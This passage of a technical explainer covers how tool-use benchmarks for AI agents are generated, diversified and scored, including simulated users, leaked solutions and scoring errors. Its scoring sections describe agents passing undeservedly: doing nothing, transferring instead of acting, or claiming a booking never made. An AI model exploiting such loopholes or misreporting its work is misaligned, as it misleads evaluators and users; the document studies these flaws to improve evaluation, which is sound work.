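S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + λ₀) / (Σ C⁺(c, t′) + |T| λ₀),

where the sum runs over all tools t′, and |T| is the number of tools. This is the share of plausible continuations of c that went on to t, with λ₀ = 0.1 added to each count so that no score is zero. S⁻ is the same calculation for C⁻. The sampler chooses t with a probability proportional to

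( S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ )^a.

The weight λ sets how much the negative evidence counts, and Keren and colleagues use λ = 1. The exponent a starts at 3 and falls towards 1 during training, so the sampler gradually explores more and stays less close to what it has already learned.

Suppose the sampler for the airline desk has just produced `book_flight` and `cancel_booking`. In earlier plausible sequences, `issue_refund` came next eight times and a second `cancel_booking` came next twice. The judge has rejected a second cancellation six times. With a = 1, the refund has a probability of 96%, the second cancellation 0.4%, and each of the three untried tools 1.2%. Each untried tool is more likely to be picked than the second cancellation, so the sampler keeps testing new combinations. With a = 3, it would pick the refund almost every time.

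On the airline domain, the judge accepted 6.7% of the sequences when the sampler picked tools uniformly at random, 16.7% when the sampler had learned only from the hand-made tasks, and 86.7% with the fully trained model. These rates match 2, 5 and 26 out of 30, which suggests small samples, but the improvement is too large to be luck. The table of implausible runs added 20 percentage points after 800 attempts.

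### Choosing sequences that differ

The trained sampler produces 2,000 different sequences for each domain. TASTE then selects enough to match the number of tasks in the hand-made benchmark (50 for airline, 114 each for retail and telecom) by measuring how far apart any two sequences are.

The measure is a weighted edit distance, the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one sequence into the other. Inserting or deleting a call adds 1. Replacing a tool adds 0.33 if both tools are of the same type (both read data or both change it) and their names start with the same word, as with `search_direct_flight` and `search_onestop_flight`. It adds 0.66 if only the type matches, and 1 if the types differ. On the airline desk, the chains `search_flights` → `book_flight` and `find_customer` → `book_flight` are 0.66 apart, because both lookups only read data but their names start with different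 words. Adding a cancellation and a refund to either chain puts it 2 away from the original.

K-medoids clustering then picks K sequences from the pool to minimize the total distance from each sequence to its nearest pick. The picks, called medoids, are typical members of their groups. If the judge rejects a medoid, the next-closest member of the group replaces it. Sampling and clustering together cost about $10 per domain, compared with about $2.50 for each task the pipeline writes, hardens and checks, so trying for broader coverage costs little.

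Choosing medoids spreads the tasks over the pool but leaves out unusual sequences. Keren and colleagues intend this because they think a benchmark should reflect common patterns instead of isolated outliers. A developer looking for rare failures might prefer the outliers.

### How much wider the coverage is

Keren and colleagues compare the tool sequences in their gold solutions with those in a corrected version of τ²-bench. The type-token ratio is the number of different runs of tool calls divided by the total number of runs, averaged over run lengths of two to six calls. A value of 1 means that no run repeats. The edit distance is averaged over all pairs of tasks. The telecom figures include only tools that change something.

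| | Airline: hand-made | Airline: TASTE | Retail: hand-made | Retail: TASTE | Telecom: hand-made | Telecom: TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per gold solution | 2.84 | 11.36 | 4.82 | 10.66 | 4.53 | 6.50 |
| Different sequences | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 75 of 114 | 114 of 114 | 94 of 114 | 114 of 114 |
| Different runs of two | 20 | 133 | 65 | 127 | 57 | 279 |
| Different runs of three | 24 | 333 | 92 | 418 | 86 | 365 |
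| Type-token ratio | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Edit distance | 3.76 | 8.42 | 4.89 | 7.07 | 4.32 | 5.50 |

The largest gains are in the airline domain, where the type-token ratio rises by 111% and the edit distance by 124%. In telecom, the edit distance rises by only 27%.

Much of the rise in edit distance comes from longer solutions. Two sequences of three calls can be at most 3 edits apart, while two sequences of eleven calls can be up to 11 apart. Dividing the average distance by the average length is a rough correction, but it turns the rise into a fall in all three domains. For airline tasks, the distance per call falls from 1.32 to 0.74.

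Length doesn't explain the type-token ratio in the same way, because longer sequences give short runs more chances to repeat, which lowers the ratio. But the average also includes runs of five and six calls, which rarely repeat even when a program picks tools at random. For runs of two, the ratio rises only from 0.20 to 0.26 in the airline domain and falls from 0.15 to 0.12 in retail.

The 14 tools allow 196 possible sequences of two consecutive calls. The hand-made airline tasks contain 10% of them, and TASTE's tasks contain 68%. For sequences of three calls, the shares are 0.9% and 12%. Many of the possible sequences make no sense, so the tasks may cover a larger share of the useful ones.

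Even these counts make the hand-made tasks look narrower than they are, because their gold solutions often omit lookups. The gold solution for Mei Davis's task, for example, has one call, but the agent has to find her order first. Keren and colleagues therefore also used the shortest successful run by any agent on each task, or the gold solution if every run failed. By this measure, the hand-made airline tasks involve 41 different sequences of two consecutive calls and TASTE's involve 135, more than three times as many. With gold solutions alone, the ratio is nearly seven. The comparison based on agents' runs is better evidence that TASTE widens coverage, because it describes what agents do to solve the tasks.

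A simpler alternative to TASTE is to ask a strong model for varied sequences. Keren and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the airline policy, the tools and the hand-made solutions, and asked for 100 sequences. They compared these with 100 sequences of the same lengths from TASTE's sampler. TASTE produced 68 different sequences and GPT-6 Luna produced 56. TASTE also had a higher type-token ratio (0.84 compared with 0.49). The edit distances were close (3.51 for TASTE and 3.34 for GPT-6 Luna), and GPT-6 Luna spread its calls slightly more evenly over the tools.

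The comparison covers sequences before clustering, and nobody checked which of the 200 were plausible, so some of TASTE's extra variety might come from implausible sequences. The small edit distances also suggest that these sequences were much shorter than those in the finished benchmark. The result favours TASTE's sampler, but it doesn't show that the complete pipeline works better than repeatedly asking a language model for sequences and discarding the duplicates.

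### Plausible according to whom

In TASTE, Gemini-3-Flash labels the training sequences and also judges the finished sampler and the medoids. The acceptance rate of 86.7% therefore shows how well the sampler has learned to produce sequences that Gemini-3-Flash labels plausible. TASTE covers only that kind of sequence, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure how well such sequences match what customers need.

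The judge can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a sequence. Its instructions favour accepting uncommon sequences and allow sequences that combine several unrelated goals. One retail sequence it accepted became a task in which a customer asks for the list of product categories three times. The third time, she claims she accidentally closed the previous list. Such a sequence raises the coverage figures, but few real customers would need it.

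If the judge wrongly rejects a common pattern, the effect is similar to that of a missing arrow. The pattern goes into the table of implausible runs, the sampler produces it less often, and the finished benchmark does not include it. The small constant λ₀ keeps the pattern's probability above zero, so it can come up again during training, but the same model will judge it again.

Some filter is still necessary. When the sampler picked tools uniformly at random, the judge rejected 14 sequences out of 15. Random sequences would also score very well on the diversity measures, so without a plausibility check a developer could raise coverage by adding nonsense. This is a good reason to use a judge, but not to trust one model's judgement completely. People who know the domain could review samples of both the sequences it accepted and those it rejected. If an agent is already in use, the developer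 could also run the judge on sequences from real conversations and count how many it rejects.

### Even coverage and real demand

TASTE's tasks spread calls more evenly across the tools than the hand-made tasks do. In the airline domain, entropy, a measure of this evenness, is 35% higher. The more even spread helps a developer find faults but makes the average score a poorer estimate of performance in ordinary use, as does IntellAgent's way of combining policy rules.

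Real tool use can be very uneven. *TraceLab* (2026) analyses more than 4,000 sessions with the coding agents Claude and Codex. Claude has 54 tools, and the three most common account for over 80% of its calls. A benchmark that used all 54 equally would give those three less than 6%. The top three of Codex's 31 tools account for 95% of its calls. Coding is an extreme case, because the most common tool runs commands and a command can do almost anything, so the calls are more varied than the tool names suggest.

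Reliability engineers describe demand with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of request a system receives and how often each occurs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) writes it as p = (p₁, …, p_K), where p_k is the probability that a request belongs to kind k, estimated from a log of past use. If s_k is an agent's success rate on kind k, its expected success rate in use is

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_K s_K.

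A benchmark with the same number of tasks of each kind reports the plain average of the s_k instead.

On the airline desk, seven of the nine chains include `cancel_booking`. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of booking-only tasks and 40% of tasks with a cancellation. Its expected score on a benchmark with one task per chain would be 52%. If 90% of the airline's callers only want to book and the rest need a cancellation, the agent would succeed with about 90% of all callers. The 52% is useful to a developer who wants to know that cancellations need work, but it would badly mislead an airline deciding whether to use the agent.

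*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example from reading comprehension rather than agents. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of questions and 55.2% on another. Its success rate would be 73% on an equal mix of the two, and 87% on a mix with nine questions from the easier set for every one from the harder set. These mixes are illustrative, as were those in the original evaluation, because nobody had measured how often real users ask each type of question. Logs of real use help with this, but they can contain few examples of important kinds of request, and privacy rules may limit what a developer can learn from them.

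The same mismatch appears across fields of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. Agent development concentrates on programming, while most employment and economic value lie elsewhere. A generator that covers every path through a set of programming tools would not correct that imbalance.

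A developer can still generate tasks evenly across kinds of request and weight the scores afterwards, as long as each task is labelled with its kind. This keeps enough rare tasks to find faults and gives an estimate of performance in ordinary use. Weighting works only for kinds of request that the benchmark contains. If 30% of the airline's callers want to cancel a ticket they bought last week, and the graph has no arrow from `find_customer` to `cancel_booking`, the developer has no score to weight by 30%.

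## Writing the scenario and the user's request

A sampled path is only a list of tool names. Turning `search_flights` → `book_flight` into a user's request for a cheap ticket to Rome also requires a person with a reason to call, database records, arguments for the tool calls, and a plan for what the user says first and what they withhold. A language model supplies most of these details, usually with the solution in its prompt.

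### From tool names to a conversation

TaskBench gives GPT-4 the sampled tools and the arrows between them, and GPT-4 writes a request that needs all the tools. Shen and colleagues write this step as BackInstruct₁(G_s) → I, where G_s is the sampled part of the graph and I is the request. The sample contains no arguments, so in a second step GPT-4 fills them in from the request. This step is BackInstruct₂(G_s, I) → {P, Ḡ}, where P is a list of steps in words and Ḡ is the sample with its arguments. The requests don't draw on a database, so the arguments only have to match the wording.

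A benchmark that runs its tools also needs stored records that the arguments in tool calls can refer to. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with requests from existing tool-use datasets and keeps those that involve reading or changing stored data. For each request, a language model specifies the kinds of record, the tools and the conditions for using them, and then writes the code. A model also generates several starting databases, with entries such as a doctor's name and phone number, and the developers make some harder by including more records. Each database has to load without errors and contain enough information for several tool calls. Neither check tests whether the records resemble real ones.

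If the task includes a simulated user, the pipeline also writes private instructions for it. In the τ-bench family, these contain a persona, the facts the user knows and doesn't know, a goal, and any special instructions for the task (Jain and Sandhu, 2026, *UserProxyBench*). The simulated user also receives general guidelines to reveal information gradually, wait until the agent asks for it, and invent nothing.

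These instructions leave out the possibility that the user gives up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user ends the conversation only when it has reached its goal. A real caller who hears that the cheapest ticket costs €140 might decide to take the train instead.

### Requests that give away their solution

The model writing the request knows the solution and has to make every tool on the path necessary. The easiest way to do that is to mention what each tool does, in order. The request then works as a recipe. Here are four ways Mara's call could begin:

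| Opening request | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|
| "Search for flights from Oslo to Rome on 12 June, then book F31 for customer C204." | Nothing |
| "Look up the flights from Oslo to Rome on 12 June, then book me the cheapest." | Which flight is cheapest and who is calling |
| "Please book me the cheapest flight from Oslo to Rome on 12 June." | The same, and that it has to search before it books |
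| "I have to be in Rome on 12 June and I can't spend much." | The same, and where Mara is leaving from |

With the first version, an agent can copy C204 and F31 into `book_flight` and skip the search. Final-state evaluation can't detect this because the database ends up the same. The developer would still count the task as covering two tools and the arrow between them, although it tests neither searching nor comparing prices. Similarly, if a path starts with `find_customer`, including the customer number in the request makes the lookup unnecessary.

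Yang and colleagues forbid such leaks. A second model checks the user's messages for tool names, internal identifiers and database details, and the pipeline rewrites any message that contains them. This check would catch an identifier such as "F31" but not an instruction such as "look up the flights, then book". Their method also reveals some of the order of the steps, because it cuts the solution into consecutive pieces and writes one user message for each. It reveals only a little, since the average task has 1.69 user messages for about six tool calls.

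Preventing leaks can conflict with ensuring that a task has one clear answer. *When Tools Fail* requires a separate model to reconstruct the dependencies from the request alone, and a request that spells out its steps passes most easily. Mara's vaguest opening leaks the least, but the agent can't book anything until it learns where she is.

A simulated user can leak information even if the opening request doesn't. Jain and Sandhu had seven models play the user on 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. The simulated users' most common fault was giving information too early, with 480 cases in 2,618 conversations. In one conversation they examined, the user began with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number, so the agent never had to ask who was calling.

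These early disclosures lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 percentage points on average, and in many comparisons the rate rose. Among successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls when the user disclosed too much, so it got the same score for less work. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions. The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and applied the criteria for these judgements, and one author checked only a small sample.

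The safest remedy is to keep the information from the simulated user. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), where agents have to infer what a user prefers, the simulator never receives the preferences. In *MultiVerse* (2026), people write requests with a detail missing, such as the time of a family dinner. The simulator receives only these missing details (268 across 199 tasks) and declines to answer other questions, so the agent can't ask the user for something it should look up. The drawback is that the simulated user can answer very few questions about their own life.

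### What ratings of naturalness establish

Shen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 writes better requests when it is shown the arrows. In the free version, GPT-4 saw descriptions of all the tools and some examples written by people, and chose the tools itself. Three domain experts rated 50 samples from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

| What GPT-4 worked from | Naturalness | Complexity | Alignment |
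|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tools with arrows | 3.89 | 4.01 | 3.66 |
| Sampled tools without arrows | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.62 |
| Free choice of tools | 2.18 | 2.01 | 3.64 |

The arrows raised naturalness by 0.45 and complexity by 0.74 but barely changed alignment, which is how well the stored tool calls fulfil the request. The gains are reasonable evidence that the arrows help GPT-4 find a sensible connection between tools that a sampler has picked.

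The low scores for free choice are harder to interpret. Complexity partly reflects the number of tools, which the sampler sets in the first two versions and GPT-4 sets in the third. For naturalness, the experts rated how reasonable a request was, including how typical the dependencies between its tools were, and not only whether the wording sounded human. A stiffly worded request for a common combination of tools could therefore score well.

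The ratings are even weaker evidence of whether real users make such requests. The experts saw no requests from real users for comparison, so a 3.89 might be close to what those would have scored or far below it. Raters also can't tell from reading a request how often people make it. Even a request that follows the airline desk's path from booking to refund might get a 4 if GPT-4 wrote it fluently.

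### Leaving out the steps on purpose

MCP-Bench deals with recipe-like requests by rewriting them. After a task passes the quality filter, the pipeline produces a second version that states the goal in conversational language and omits the tool names and steps. This version keeps the numbers and other exact values the task needs, such as the quantity to convert in a unit conversion.

The rewritten request doesn't name the useful tools, so it tests whether the agent can choose tools rather than follow instructions. Wang and colleagues make that choice harder by adding ten irrelevant servers to each task, with more than 100 tools in total.

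A rewritten request may still reveal which tools it needs. In one example, a user plans a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver. The request names no tools, but it asks for active alerts, visitor centre hours, campsites, events, driving distances, elevation changes and turn-by-turn directions. The available tools include `getAlerts`, `getVisitorCenters`, `getCampgrounds`, `getEvents`, `maps_distance_matrix`, `maps_elevation` and `maps_directions`. An agent could work out most of the solution by matching words in the request to tool names. The user also insists on "actual numbers backed up by real data", which sounds more like a grading rule than something a hiker would say.

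Vagueness also complicates the scoring. The judge model sees both versions of the task, while the agent sees only the vague one and has no user to ask. An agent may lose points for a sensible interpretation of the vague version that differs from the original. GPT-5, the best of the 20 models, scored 0.749 out of 1 overall. That score alone doesn't show how much the vague wording lowered it, since difficulty with tools or planning would lower it too.

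### Untidy users

The hiker still puts everything into one orderly message. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, argue that real users are messier, and that this is what makes tool use hard. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, is based on patterns they found in a large collection of user logs. People combine several simple requests in one message, so the agent has to work out which calls depend on each other and which can run at the same time. They leave out things they have already mentioned, or refer to them with a word like "it". They also switch between giving tasks, answering questions and chatting, so the agent has to decide when to call a tool, ask a question or just reply.

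To build the benchmark, Yu and colleagues gave a language model real messages as examples and had it draft conversations involving about 1,600 publicly available APIs. The model wrote several candidates for each task, and experts chose and edited the best. Other models then attempted the tasks, and five experts corrected the tool calls and marked which calls depended on others.

Even with real messages to imitate, the model wrote dialogue that was too well organised. In one draft, the user asks about the weather in Beijing and then asks, "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" An expert changed the second question to "How about Shanghai?" Nine experts spent a month on the whole process. The quality rate rose from 62% to 100% over repeated reviews of 20% samples. The benchmark has 256 conversations with four tasks each, for a total of 1,024 tasks.

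Yu and colleagues tested 57 models from 2025 or earlier. The best, a thinking version of Gemini 2.0, completed all four tasks in 14.45% of the conversations. The model is better at individual tasks than this figure suggests. It solved 61% of them, and four independent tasks with that success rate would all succeed only 14% of the time.

The model was right on 95% of the messages that needed no tool, 57% of those that needed one tool, 52% of those that needed a clarifying question and 40% of those that needed several tools. Its accuracy also fell from 78% on the first task of a conversation to 50% on the fourth. Across models, accuracy was lower in conversations where the type of task changed more often, in some cases by as much as 30%.

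Yu and colleagues conclude that simple but realistic user behaviour challenges models more than artificially complex tasks do. They show that models score much higher on other benchmarks, with GPT-5 scoring 96.7% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench and 5.9% on WildToolBench. But the two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks and scoring as well as their users, and the 5.9% requires four successes in a row. Real users also often combine several requests in one message, which makes the task more complex, so low scores on such messages could reflect either realism or complexity.

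Running the same task with an ideal and a non-ideal user gives a cleaner comparison. Yang and colleagues designed RUT-Bench this way. Each of its 234 basic tasks has one ideal user and six non-ideal ones, which makes 1,638 versions. A language model writes the ideal user's messages and then rewrites them to introduce one fault at a time. The table shows the average success rates of the five strongest proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

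| The user | Success rate | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 42.9% | |
| Switches goals | 39.3% | 3.6 |
| Is impatient or hostile | 38.1% | 4.8 |
| Adds irrelevant information | 35.9% | 7.0 |
| Makes contradictory demands | 33.7% | 9.2 |
| Mentions parameters that don't exist | 31.8% | 11.1 |
| Leaves out essential details | 23.5% | 19.4 |

On this benchmark, at least, most of the difficulty comes from the tasks rather than from non-ideal users. The models failed 57% of the tasks even with ideal users, often because they called tools in the wrong order. Non-ideal users raised the failure rate by another nine points on average.

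The drop would be smaller still with a realistic mix of users. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, and 22.6% had a non-ideal user. If the six kinds of non-ideal user were equally common, the models' average success rate would be 40.8%, about two points below the rate for ideal users. If all non-ideal users left out details, it would be 38.5%. People may write differently to an airline than to a chatbot.

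The largest drop, for requests with missing details, may partly reflect good behaviour. Yang and colleagues want agents to infer what is missing from the context, and they criticise models for stopping to ask. The user's messages are written beforehand, so they can't respond to an agent's question. But if Mara forgot to say which day she was travelling, an airline would want its agent to ask before buying the ticket.

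### Simulated users compared with people

Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated users with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 participants to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people for most tasks, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, at rates of up to 77.8%.

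The simulated users were easier for agents to deal with than people were, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators tended to give names, e-mail addresses and order numbers at the start. When something went wrong, they tended to suggest another approach, while people were more likely to complain.

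Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used only 18 retail tasks but recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They sorted the tasks by how often their agent, GPT-4o, had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. Simulated users therefore made some tasks look too hard and others too easy.

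Chance probably explains part of the first result. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were merely difficult. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%.

An average can also hide large differences between groups of users. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated user predicted results less accurately for the second group.

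The people in both studies were playing a part from a script and had no order or ticket of their own at stake, so they may have been more patient than real customers, or less careful. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) avoids this by starting from real conversations. At each of the customer's turns, the simulator writes its own message, which the researchers compare with the customer's. They also generate whole conversations, but if one is unrealistic, the cause could be the simulated assistant instead of the simulated customer.

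Telling simulators to be rude is not enough to make them behave like people. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaces such hand-written instructions with an automated search. A language model repeatedly revises a program that writes personas, and the search keeps versions whose conversations resemble human ones on 19 features, such as message length and how often the user objects. For the customer-service tasks, the human examples were 495 conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues. Annotators who didn't know which users were simulated judged the new simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice the rate for the standard simulators.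 This is stronger evidence of realism than TaskBench's ratings, but it concerns only how users talk, since their goals still come from the benchmark.

A simulator can lower an agent's score without being more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes user models trained on real conversations, which reduce assistants' apparent performance, exposing weaknesses that don't show up with cooperative simulators. Zhou and colleagues also found lower success rates with specialised user models, but they attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex roles. One of these models, UserLM-8B, scored 62.0 on their index, compared with 76.0 for the best general-purpose simulator and 92.7 for people.

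### When a complete request is the better test

When users behave realistically, their own mistakes affect the agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and found that the user was the main cause in 62.2% of them and the agent in 24.5%. With simulated users, the agent was the main cause in 48.9%. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, the same agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the user.

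A developer testing whether an agent can plan a sequence of calls or fill in arguments has good reason to use complete requests. "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" tests whether the agent puts the right city into the right argument. "How about Shanghai?" also requires the agent to remember the user's earlier question, so a wrong answer could come from forgetting that question or from filling in the argument incorrectly. Tests with complete requests are also easier to reproduce, because no second model controls what the agent is told and when.

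A request can be complete without revealing the solution. Mara could write, "I'm customer C204. Please book me the cheapest flight from Oslo to Rome on 12 June." The agent doesn't have to ask her what she wants, but it still has to search, compare prices and book. If the developer also wants to test `find_customer`, Mara can give her e-mail address instead of her customer number.

A high score on such requests is evidence about planning with clear instructions, not about customer service in general. A developer who needs to know about both can run each task with two kinds of user, as RUT-Bench does. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 44.0% of the tasks when the user was ideal and on 24.8% when the user left out essential details. The first number measures how well it carries out clear requests, and the 19-point drop measures the effect of the missing details.

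## Whether the stored solution is correct

Replaying a gold solution proves that its calls run and shows what they do to the database. Because the replay doesn't use the request, it can't show that the user asked for this result, that the agent can find all the information it needs, or that no other result would serve the user just as well.

### What a successful replay leaves open

The task is broken in each of the following cases, even though Mara's gold solution, a search followed by a booking of F31, replays without an error.

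The generator model might add a detail that makes the stored solution, flight F31, wrong. For example, it might write that Mara needs the cheapest flight that lands before noon, even though F31 lands at 3 p.m. An agent that books F32, which lands at 11 a.m., would then be marked as failing even though it did what Mara asked.

The model might also leave out information the agent needs. If the request says only "in June" and Mara's private instructions don't mention the 12th, the date appears only in the gold solution, and the agent can't get it by asking her.

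A clear and complete request can still have two correct answers. If F31 and F32 tie for the cheapest flight at €140, either is correct, but the key contains only F31. Asking Mara to choose doesn't help the agent much, because her instructions give her no preference.

A replay also depends on the tools' code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checks four benchmarks for tools that don't make the changes they're supposed to make. In one of them, MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records, the code meant to write to the records changes nothing. If `cancel_booking` had this fault, it could report success while leaving the booking active, and the pipeline would store that database as the target. An agent that ignored a customer's request to cancel would then pass. Δτ-Bench guards against this by requiring each call to have its intended effect, not just finish without an error.

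### Scoring by calls, by final state or by a model judge

A correct stored solution can still lead to wrong verdicts, depending on what the benchmark compares. It can compare the agent's calls with the stored calls, compare the final databases that the two sets of calls produce, or ask a language model whether the agent succeeded. The table shows the verdict each method would probably give for five agents on Mara's task. In the second row, F32 also costs €140. In the last row, every flight is full, so the stored solution is a search with no booking.

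| What the agent does | Should it pass? | Exact sequence of calls | Final state | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks Mara up, searches and books F31 | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Searches and books F32, which costs the same | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Searches and books F31, but tells Mara it cost €210 | No | Pass | Pass | Fail, if the judge checks the price |
| Tells Mara the flight is booked without booking it | No | Fail | Fail | Pass, if the judge trusts the reply |
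| Does nothing when every flight is full | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Comparing an agent's exact sequence of tool calls with the stored solution penalises agents for solving the task in a different way. A developer can relax the comparison by ignoring extra lookups, but then has to decide for every tool which differences matter. Evaluating the final state avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish an agent that rightly refuses from one that does nothing.

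An agent that returns empty responses scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks because it leaves the database in the same state as an agent that looks up the ticket, reads the rules and refuses a forbidden change. The GPT-4o agent that Zhu and colleagues use for comparison scored 35%.

People wrote those tasks, so the do-nothing result isn't evidence against generated ones. But a generator can easily recreate the problem. If a sampled path contains only lookups, the target state equals the starting state, and an agent that does nothing passes. A pipeline can prevent this by requiring every path to change the database, or by also checking the agent's reply. Developers can measure the effect with little effort by running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score beside the others.

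A model judge doesn't need an exact match, so it can recognise that F32 is as good as F31, but it can also accept plain errors. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post on the blog of Zhu's co-author Daniel Kang, gives an example from WebArena, which tests agents on websites. Asked how long a route takes, an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the judge marked it correct, although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

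### How often experts reject the verdict

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks: A Validity Audit of Tool-Calling Evaluation*. (A different paper, by Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, has the same main title.) They ran one agent on each of four benchmark families and had three experts read the complete record of 496 tasks, including the calls, their results and the final reply. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

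| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Final database and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge, comparing the answer with reference claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Calls and the state of a simulator | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

These figures describe complete scoring systems, and only some of the 92 errors came from a wrong gold solution. The figures also depend on the agent, because one that often finds unusual but valid solutions will receive more unfair failures than one that always takes the obvious route. The auditors used Kimi-K2.6 for τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 for the rest, so the differences between the rows don't come from the scoring method alone.

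On τ²-bench, eight of the 11 errors were unfair failures and three were undeserved passes. In one of the failures, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. Its calls and the final database matched the key, but the scoring program searched the reply for "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling. The audit lists this task under retail, although it concerns flights. Replaying the calls could not have exposed the mistake, because the wrong number was in the check on the reply.

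One of the undeserved passes resembles the do-nothing result. A user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without making the returns. The agent passed because the database hadn't changed and the rubric didn't explicitly require the returns.

BFCL's errors come partly from comparing irrelevant details. In a set of 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, the agent failed 25, 20 of them because the final states did not match. Some mismatches reflected real mistakes, such as leaving out a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request.

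LiveMCPBench's scores were also unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on the same 95 tasks 23 times, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. For each task, a model writes a new list of key points and a judge model decides whether the agent met them, so the standard for success can change from one run to the next.

The agent's own behaviour also varied, and the 23 runs don't separate the two causes. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing in each run, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. The scores varied at least that much, which could be due to chance on each task or to a problem that affects many tasks at once, such as a tool that stops responding. Scoring the same recorded runs several times would show how much of the variation comes from the judge.

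Vaghasiya and colleagues propose using programs to check facts, such as whether a booking exists, and a model to judge only qualities such as the clarity of a confirmation. Their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, works this way, and the model can't overrule a failed check. Across 70 tasks and six models, its verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). In the other 19, it failed agents that the experts had passed. The design is sensible, but the comparison with other benchmarks favours it because the same team designed the tasks and the checks together.

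### A verifier that sees part of the solution

Fixing the scoring doesn't help if the request and the gold solution don't match. In TASTE, Keren and colleagues test for this by having an agent attempt every generated task. This verifier talks to the simulated user like any other agent, but it also receives the gold calls, shuffled and with some arguments hidden. The task passes if the verifier reaches the target state. Otherwise the pipeline generates the task again, and after repeated failures it switches to a different tool sequence.

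The hints make the check less likely to reject difficult tasks. Without them, if the verifier failed, the developer would not know whether the task was impossible or the verifier was too weak. Even with the hints, the verifier has to put the calls in order and find the missing arguments.

Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on the hand-made tasks of τ²-bench, which has a corrected edition. They counted a task as invalid if the correction had changed an action or substantially rewritten the instruction, counted it as valid if the correction had changed nothing, and left out tasks with minor fixes. Precision here is the share of tasks the verifier passed that are valid, and recall is the share of valid tasks that it passed.

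| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 86 |
| Invalid tasks among them | 8 | 9 |
| Precision of the verifier | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Recall of the verifier | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Precision if every task passed | 0.84 | 0.90 |

As the last row shows, a verifier that accepted everything would already have a precision of 0.84 or 0.90, because most of the tasks were valid. The number of invalid tasks that pass matters more, and the test contained only 17 invalid tasks. The airline figures mean that none of the eight invalid tasks passed. That could be luck, since a verifier that wrongly passes 30% of invalid tasks would still reject all eight about 6% of the time. The retail figures imply that about 64 of the 77 valid tasks and two of the nine invalid ones passed.

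Precision also depends on how many tasks are invalid to begin with. Let v be the share of valid tasks, r the share of valid tasks that pass and f the share of invalid tasks that pass. Then

precision = r·v / (r·v + f·(1 − v)).

With the retail values (r = 0.83, f = 0.22 and v = 0.90), this gives 0.97. If only half of the newly generated tasks were valid, the same verifier would have a precision of 0.79, so about one in five of the tasks it passed would be invalid. Keren and colleagues conclude that any task that passes is almost certainly valid, but this holds only if their generator makes about as few mistakes as the people who wrote τ²-bench and the verifier catches a model's mistakes as easily as a person's.

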